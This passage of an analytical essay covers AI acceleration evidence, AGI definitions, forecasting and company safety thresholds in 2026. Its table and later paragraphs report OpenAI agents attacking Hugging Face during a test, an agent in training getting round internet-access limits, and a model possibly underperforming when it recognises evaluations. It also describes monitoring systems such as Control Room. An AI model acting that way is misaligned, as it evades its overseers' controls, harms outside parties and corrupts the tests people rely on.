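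METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index to compare how fast the company's scores grew before and after October 2025. It estimates that they have grown 1.9 times as fast since then (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If both estimates are right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

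The result depends on how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' are.

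Measures of activity inside the company have risen much more than measures of progress.

| What someone measured at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to spring 2026 | About 8 times |
| Productivity with the best internal model, compared with no AI, by employees' own estimates | About 12 times |
| Rate at which models' scores improve, compared with before October 2025 | About 1.9 times |

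The employees may be overestimating, especially since some of the figures came from informal Slack polls. But they could also be right about their own tasks even if research as a whole speeds up less, because research also depends on experiments that take time and chips, and on ideas that get harder to find. Economists found the same pattern in programming, where far more code led to only somewhat more software.

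The reported productivity gain was twice what staff had estimated a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If both estimates were accurate and applied to research as a whole, the newer model would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition if its score was less than about five points above Mythos 5's. Slack polls can't support a conclusion that important, but a careful version of the comparison could.

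Before METR's report, people drew very different conclusions from the available evidence. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others were more tentative, writing in a paper that some extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

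This disagreement is partly about definitions. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of Cunningham's group, points out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI's abilities to its improvement. Others mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or fully autonomous improvement. Amodei's claim is true on the loosest definition, but it would also have been true years earlier. The process is not complete on the strictest definition, even at his own company, where Claude leads some of the work but does none of it entirely alone.

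The other part is about facts. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Claude Mythos Preview's unusually large rise on Anthropic's index, considers whether the model was simply bigger than its predecessors, in which case progress might slow again once growth in computing returned to its trend. The essay also mentions that Naam converted the model's score to Epoch AI's public scale and found a less impressive rise, though his graph seems to give the wrong score for an older model. METR later found a faster trend that extra training computation did not explain, which counts against a brief jump caused by size.

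Naam could not have seen most of that evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. Naam may therefore have described the public record fairly and still been wrong about what was happening inside Anthropic.

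### What does a delay cost?

If a quantity doubles every d days and people learn its value L days late, the true value is 2^(L/d) times the one they know. The table applies this to time horizons. METR's series since 2019 gives a doubling time of roughly 207 days, while its January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute were about four months.

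| Delay | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 12 months | 3.4 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 24 months | 11.5 times | 64 times | About 295 times |

Suppose an official reads that AI can do 16-hour tasks and doesn't check again for a year. If the doubling time is four months, the figure will by then have grown to 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. A plan to review the AI's work every few days might have been sensible at first, but a year later the AI could finish a whole project between reviews.

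People who follow the subject closely can make a different mistake, which is to dismiss each new model as a minor upgrade. If a company releases a model every two months, each has a time horizon only about 1.4 times that of the last, but after two years and twelve such upgrades, the horizon is 64 times as long. The steps are also hard to tell from noise, because two months of progress on the Epoch index is about 2.5 points, much less than the uncertainty in Gemini 3 Pro's score. Comparing each model with one from two years earlier would avoid both problems, and it can be done from saved results without taking a view about intelligence.

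These calculations assume that the trend continues, and they project only the time horizon. A time horizon eight times as long doesn't make AI eight times as useful or dangerous. The calculations support premise 5 with respect to AI's abilities, because a delay that would hardly matter in most areas of policy can span several generations of models. They don't show that the economy or the balance of power would change as quickly.

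### Was the problem definition, measurement or secrecy?

Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is roughly a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In August 2026 the company published a risk report covering the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading, the threshold "has already been crossed".

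METR's review came out 113 days after 15 July, long enough for something that doubles every four months to almost double. If METR is right, even a company that was looking for this change, had all the data and had written down a criterion was late to recognise it. The criterion was about the pace of progress, so doubts about whether the models were really intelligent would not explain the delay.

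Some of this delay was probably unavoidable, because nobody can confirm that an acceleration is sustained until it has lasted for a while. If the index's growth rose from 15 points a year to 1.9 times that rate, the index would be less than 7 points above its old path after six months. That is about the width of Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro. Combining the scores of several models would shorten the wait but not remove it.

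Saturated tests make measurement even harder. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its autonomy tests. As METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR thought this evidence was inadequate. The employees may have been right, but a survey that small could easily miss a gradual change, particularly if respondents got used to each new model before the next arrived.

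Forecasters have also tended to expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Greenblatt may still be nearly right, since METR would not be surprised if the true figure were about 1.3. Because he gave a number, evidence can show whether he misjudged the pace of progress without a dispute over what a word means.

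In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) to estimate the chance of an even larger change: that effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. These forecasts are still open, and a twofold acceleration in one company's test scores can't settle them because it is a different quantity.

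Secrecy makes measurement errors harder to catch because the people who might find them cannot see the data. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Anthropic was also preparing to go public and might benefit from a reputation for rapid progress, so outsiders have good reason to want the missing evidence.

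Premise 4 is false for Anthropic's own staff, who had signs of faster research before any appeared in economic data. It was closer to true for ministers and newspaper readers until the autumn of 2026, because they had to rely on company announcements or guess from released models. Sarma and colleagues had warned that such guesses would be far less reliable than monitoring by the companies themselves, and that a company might be reluctant to publish its monitoring results if its competitors didn't.

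A new definition of intelligence would have corrected few of these errors. Agreeing on what "recursive self-improvement" means would clarify the argument between Amodei and his critics, but Naam still would not have known how the unreleased models scored. Cunningham and colleagues suggest data that companies could share, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what proportion of technical advances AI produces. Outsiders could use these to estimate whether the feedback is getting stronger. But some of these numbers might help competitors, and if McCandlish's objection extends to them, only auditors or governments may get to see them.

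## Can criteria be fixed in advance, and would anyone act on them?

If people change their criteria after machines meet them, an obvious remedy is to write the criteria down beforehand. Medical researchers do something similar when they register what a trial will measure before treating the first patient, so they can't search the results afterwards for something that improved. People can still change their minds about a written criterion, but others can see the change and ask for a reason.

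Fixing criteria in advance can fail in two ways. By the time a machine meets a criterion, it may no longer measure what its author cared about, or it may still do so but nobody acts on the result.

### A checklist from 2020

In January 2020 the forecasting website Metaculus opened a question about when somebody would announce the first "weakly general" AI system. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four conditions that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. A single system has to meet them all:

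1. It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges can't tell from a person in typed conversation.
2. It scores at least 90 per cent on a test of Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for instance, "it" must be the trophy.
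3. It does as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
4. It learns the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms, using the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its exam answers or describe what it is doing in the game.

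Models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by May 2026, so the best ones could almost certainly manage the SAT. But the early version of the Metaculus question also required the system's training data to include fewer than ten SAT papers. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than that, and would have failed the condition however good it was at mathematics. Metaculus later dropped the limit, which made the condition easier to check but removed a protection against memorised answers.

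People disagree about which condition is the main obstacle. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thinks GPT-3 had already passed the pronoun test and only the Atari game remains, according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. The article garbles the SAT condition, so it is a weak source. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one where someone tries to make the machine fail.

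GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's experiment may not satisfy that condition, because the judges were lay people with only five minutes. The Loebner contest no longer takes place, so somebody else would have to organise a stricter test, and companies have little reason to build a model for it. Progress can even make passing harder, since a machine that can prove difficult theorems in minutes has to hide that ability. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about a forecasting group's predictions, points out that it might still be possible to tell an AI from a human long after AI had transformed the economy. An AI might also pass but have little economic effect, perhaps because it cost too much or regulators restricted it.

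As for the game condition, Astra learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, mostly in fewer moves than people needed. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and that Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. Those games let the player take any amount of time to act, while in *Montezuma's Revenge* a badly timed jump is fatal. Timing a jump depends more on how fast a model responds than on how general it is. Since the condition limits only the amount of play, an experimenter could perhaps pause the game while the model thinks.

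The question was still open in late October 2026, though nobody had made its conditions harder. It can stay open simply because nobody with a suitable model runs all four tests. Under the early rules, a "confident credible statement" from the developer would be enough, and if people disputed it, the question's author and two AI experts he chose would vote. So even with a literal checklist, a small panel would settle disputes, much like the one in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

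Forecasters' median date has also moved in odd ways. According to The Decoder, it was 2050 in early 2020 and later fell to January 2026. On Metaculus, the median was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025, 17 October 2027 two months later, and 23 June 2028 by 20 June 2026. In less than ten months, it had moved fourteen months later, even as models were mastering much harder tests. The shift more likely reflects growing doubt that anyone would run the tests than a stall in AI progress, so the date alone would be a misleading measure of that progress.

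By 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median was back at 3 September 2027. A quarter of the forecast probability now fell before 23 September 2026, already more than a month in the past. This can make sense because the early rules count the date when somebody first described the system publicly, even if the judges decide later that it qualifies. Forecasters may have thought there was about a one-in-four chance that an existing model already met the conditions, although some may not have updated their forecasts. A separate Metaculus question gave a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. If that is right, a year of argument over whether weakly general AI had arrived would take up more than two fifths of that time.

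The early version of the question defined a system that met its conditions as "an artificial general intelligence". The conditions have barely changed, but Metaculus now calls the same system only weakly general. Although this looks like the AI effect, the weaker name may simply be more accurate, because the early version already described its bar as arguably lower than that of another question about human-level machines.

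### Scores instead of a pass mark

A graded scale avoids having to choose a single threshold. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, first published in 2023, rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. AlphaGo, for example, gets the second-highest rating for performance but counts as narrow. Among general systems, "Emerging" means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the scale placed the leading language models at Emerging, and no public system had reached Competent, the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

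That rating is old and would be difficult to update. In 2026 Astra excelled at research mathematics but completed fewer than half of the tasks in an office-work test. Its level would depend on which tasks the raters included and how many it had to do well. A company and a critic could use the same scale and still disagree, for the reason Majumdar gave about averages over different sets of tasks.

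*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) fixes the set of abilities instead. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as an educated adult's. To measure this, it takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on decades of mental testing, and scores each out of 10. A total of 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
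|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The breakdown is more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, so calling it "57 per cent of the way to AGI" would hide the most important thing about it. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for this reason. A system could score 90 yet be unable to remember anything from one day to the next, and he doubts it would be generally intelligent. Many models compensate by rereading long records or searching stored notes. He regards this as faking a lasting memory, though others might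 compare it to a person using a diary. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 raised the same problem.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average, which makes a serious gap look small. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's total would be zero, because it has a zero for memory storage. But if it could store memories even 1 per cent as well as the standard requires, its total would jump to about 39 per cent, so a geometric mean can make a trivial improvement look like a breakthrough.

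Scales have an advantage over checklists because they record partial progress. A critic who thinks a score of 57 is too high therefore has to say which ability deserves fewer points, and others can check whether the critic would have said so earlier.

### Later agreement and adjudication

Another way is to let experts decide when the time comes. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about the chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 80 per cent. If most panellists do agree, the median expert expects this to happen by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

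These dates combine a forecast about machines with a forecast about opinions. Someone who expects the machines in 2035 but thinks most colleagues won't recognise them until 2050 should answer 2050. The AI effect could lengthen that gap even though the definition is fixed, because panellists can change their view of what an occupation involves. Once AI drafts better contracts than most lawyers, panellists may decide that a lawyer's real work is reassuring clients. That may be true, but they would be more convincing if they had said so beforehand. The institute could ask them now to write down what evidence would persuade them for each occupation.

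The panel may also expect too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while Todd found he had predicted slower progress than occurred. A late date from a panel therefore doesn't show whether its members expect AI to progress slowly or expect their colleagues to be slow to change their minds.

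*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* assumes that better evidence may not settle what AGI means. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that competent people keep disagreeing about some concepts, such as art, because the words both describe and evaluate. J. E. Aguilera Briones, who wrote the paper, thinks AGI is similar, so he designed a procedure for institutions that have to use somebody else's definition. They score the definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public claim. Then they examine who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise it.

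He tried this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim could hold under definitions based on task performance, but it did not hold under those based on levels of capability, human cognitive profiles or efficient learning. Economic definitions left it undecided without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and people who reject the concept of AGI refused to answer yes or no. His evidence came from 2024 and 2025, so these results don't cover Astra.

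Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration himself. Nobody else has tested the procedure, and he says it needs independent trials. An institution that follows it will still have to choose a definition. But he usefully asks who may revise that definition, and a law or contract could settle this in advance. If only a named body can change the criterion, and it has to publish its reasons, people will find it harder to raise the standard unnoticed.

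### Is there a fire alarm for AGI?

Suppose a criterion works and a machine meets it. In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, argued that there would still be no moment when people agreed it was time to act. He compared the situation to a smoke experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968.

Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke within six minutes. When two people secretly working for the experimenters sat with each student and ignored the smoke, only one of the ten students tested reported it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They also tested groups of three ordinary students. If each had acted independently with a 75 per cent chance of reporting the smoke, somebody would have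 reported it in 98 per cent of groups, but somebody did in only 38 per cent.

Yudkowsky argues that people look to each other to judge whether smoke means fire, while each tries to look calm. A fire alarm may be weaker evidence than smoke, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected the evidence for AGI to remain open to other interpretations, like the smoke. He recalled asking a panel of AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist named a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, the pronoun test that Metaculus later put on its list.

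He also partly defended the AI effect. People often misjudge how much thought a task requires, and the impressive tasks that machines manage first will tend to be the ones people overrated most. So people are often right to think less of such a task once a machine has done it.

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, replied in 2021 that the fire alarm comparison was misleading about fires as well as AI. People often ignore fire alarms or look for other signs before leaving, and they also leave burning buildings when no alarm has sounded. She doubted that people stay seated mainly out of embarrassment, since they may sincerely take other people's calm as evidence that the smoke is harmless. People also respond to many dangers as evidence builds up, without any single signal. She thought one person visibly taking the lead can get a group moving.

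The original experiment partly supports her. Students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had taken it for something like steam or vapour from the air conditioning. They may have been saving face, but if they meant it, they needed better evidence rather than permission to act. If officials privately believe AI is dangerous but fear ridicule, a respected colleague who speaks first could change a great deal, but that colleague will need evidence if they sincerely think the danger is small.

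### What did companies act on in 2026?

| Action | What came before it |
|---|---|
| In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test |
| In September, OpenAI restricted access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities | Astra had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity |
| Later in September, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had got round limits on its internet access |
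| In November, OpenAI tightened monitoring of its models' work inside the company | GPT-6.2 Astra had met its High threshold for AI self-improvement |
| In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

None of these decisions needed anyone to agree that AGI had arrived. Brockman's declaration in September, by contrast, mostly led to arguments about the word. Companies acted on signs of particular dangers before there was any general agreement, which fits Grace's view better than Yudkowsky's.

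OpenAI's thresholds led it to apply stricter limits to GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which also reached the Critical level. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the limits block some legitimate security research and make both models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted work. For self-improvement, OpenAI checked the model's behaviour before wider internal use, isolated its research systems better and built Control Room, which monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. It still released the model. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with admitting that the model met the threshold, but doubts the precautions would be enough when they were most needed.

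A threshold also gives only one signal, when a model crosses it. In an OpenAI test using recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Both models are at Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so the label doesn't show the increase. Thresholds also depend on reliable tests. OpenAI reported that the newer model showed more signs of recognising evaluations. A model that deliberately does worse when it recognises a test may appear to be below a threshold it has crossed. Mowshowitz raises this possibility about the biology tests, where some results were slightly worse than before.

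Anthropic's decision is the exception to the pattern of companies acting after something has gone wrong. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the start of training by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also stopped the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

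Amodei considers six weeks substantial, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It is less substantial for people trying to adapt to the technology. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 30 per cent in six weeks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he wants to slow AI development enough to proceed safely, but that stopping or pausing it would be "both infeasible and undesirable". His main reasons are the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Yudkowsky thinks nobody should build such systems with anything like present methods. Both consider the danger serious but disagree about whether to stop, and a warning would not settle that disagreement.

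Amodei may also have been the first to act. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, without waiting for its competitors. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that called for similar steps, though it might have included them even without Anthropic's commitment.

Governments have less reason to wait for such a person if they decide beforehand what they will do. Sarma and colleagues compare AI to a possible war over Taiwan, which defence planners can prepare for without agreeing on how likely it is. With a plan in place, an official who sees one of the agreed signs can follow it without having to persuade colleagues that the world has changed.

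### Can companies change the thresholds too?

Anthropic wrote its early-warning test for faster AI research so that it would not have to wait for the result. The test counts as met if the company either observes a doubling of the pace or expects one. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), an article comparing three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares, the test can be seen moving from a warning to a verdict:

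- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past.
- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

A day before the last version came out, Anthropic had said in a published document that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because one is about a particular model and the other is about where the research is going. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who had examined the question also leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July, although METR considered it plausible that it had.

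Counting expectations removes the wait for a trend to show up in test scores, but it makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions had kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts. It was also unclear what would follow, since Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy includes plans to record critical development work and to use AI to watch for threats from insiders, whether people or AI systems. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

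In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for this change, because a pause by one company may achieve little if others carry on. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, so it had not learned anything fundamentally new about the problem.

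Anthropic reduced what it had promised to do after recognising a danger. Unlike the AI effect, this did not make the danger harder to recognise, and a stable definition of intelligence would not have prevented it. The company still delayed its next model in November without the old pledge requiring it to, so a written promise was not necessary for action.

Publishing old versions makes such changes easier to notice. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the wording and dates of former safety goals. In February, Anthropic set a goal of matching or beating all its bug bounty participants combined at finding ways round the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic says it met the goal on 6 October. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, but outsiders can compare the claim with the original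 wording. Zinner found no separate announcement that Anthropic had met its threshold for faster research, so people had to read successive versions of a long financial document to find out.

Amodei's proposed legislation would take some of these decisions away from companies. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block its training or release. Other rules would limit how far AI systems could improve themselves. Companies could then no longer relax an inconvenient threshold on their own, because any change would need a public vote in Congress.
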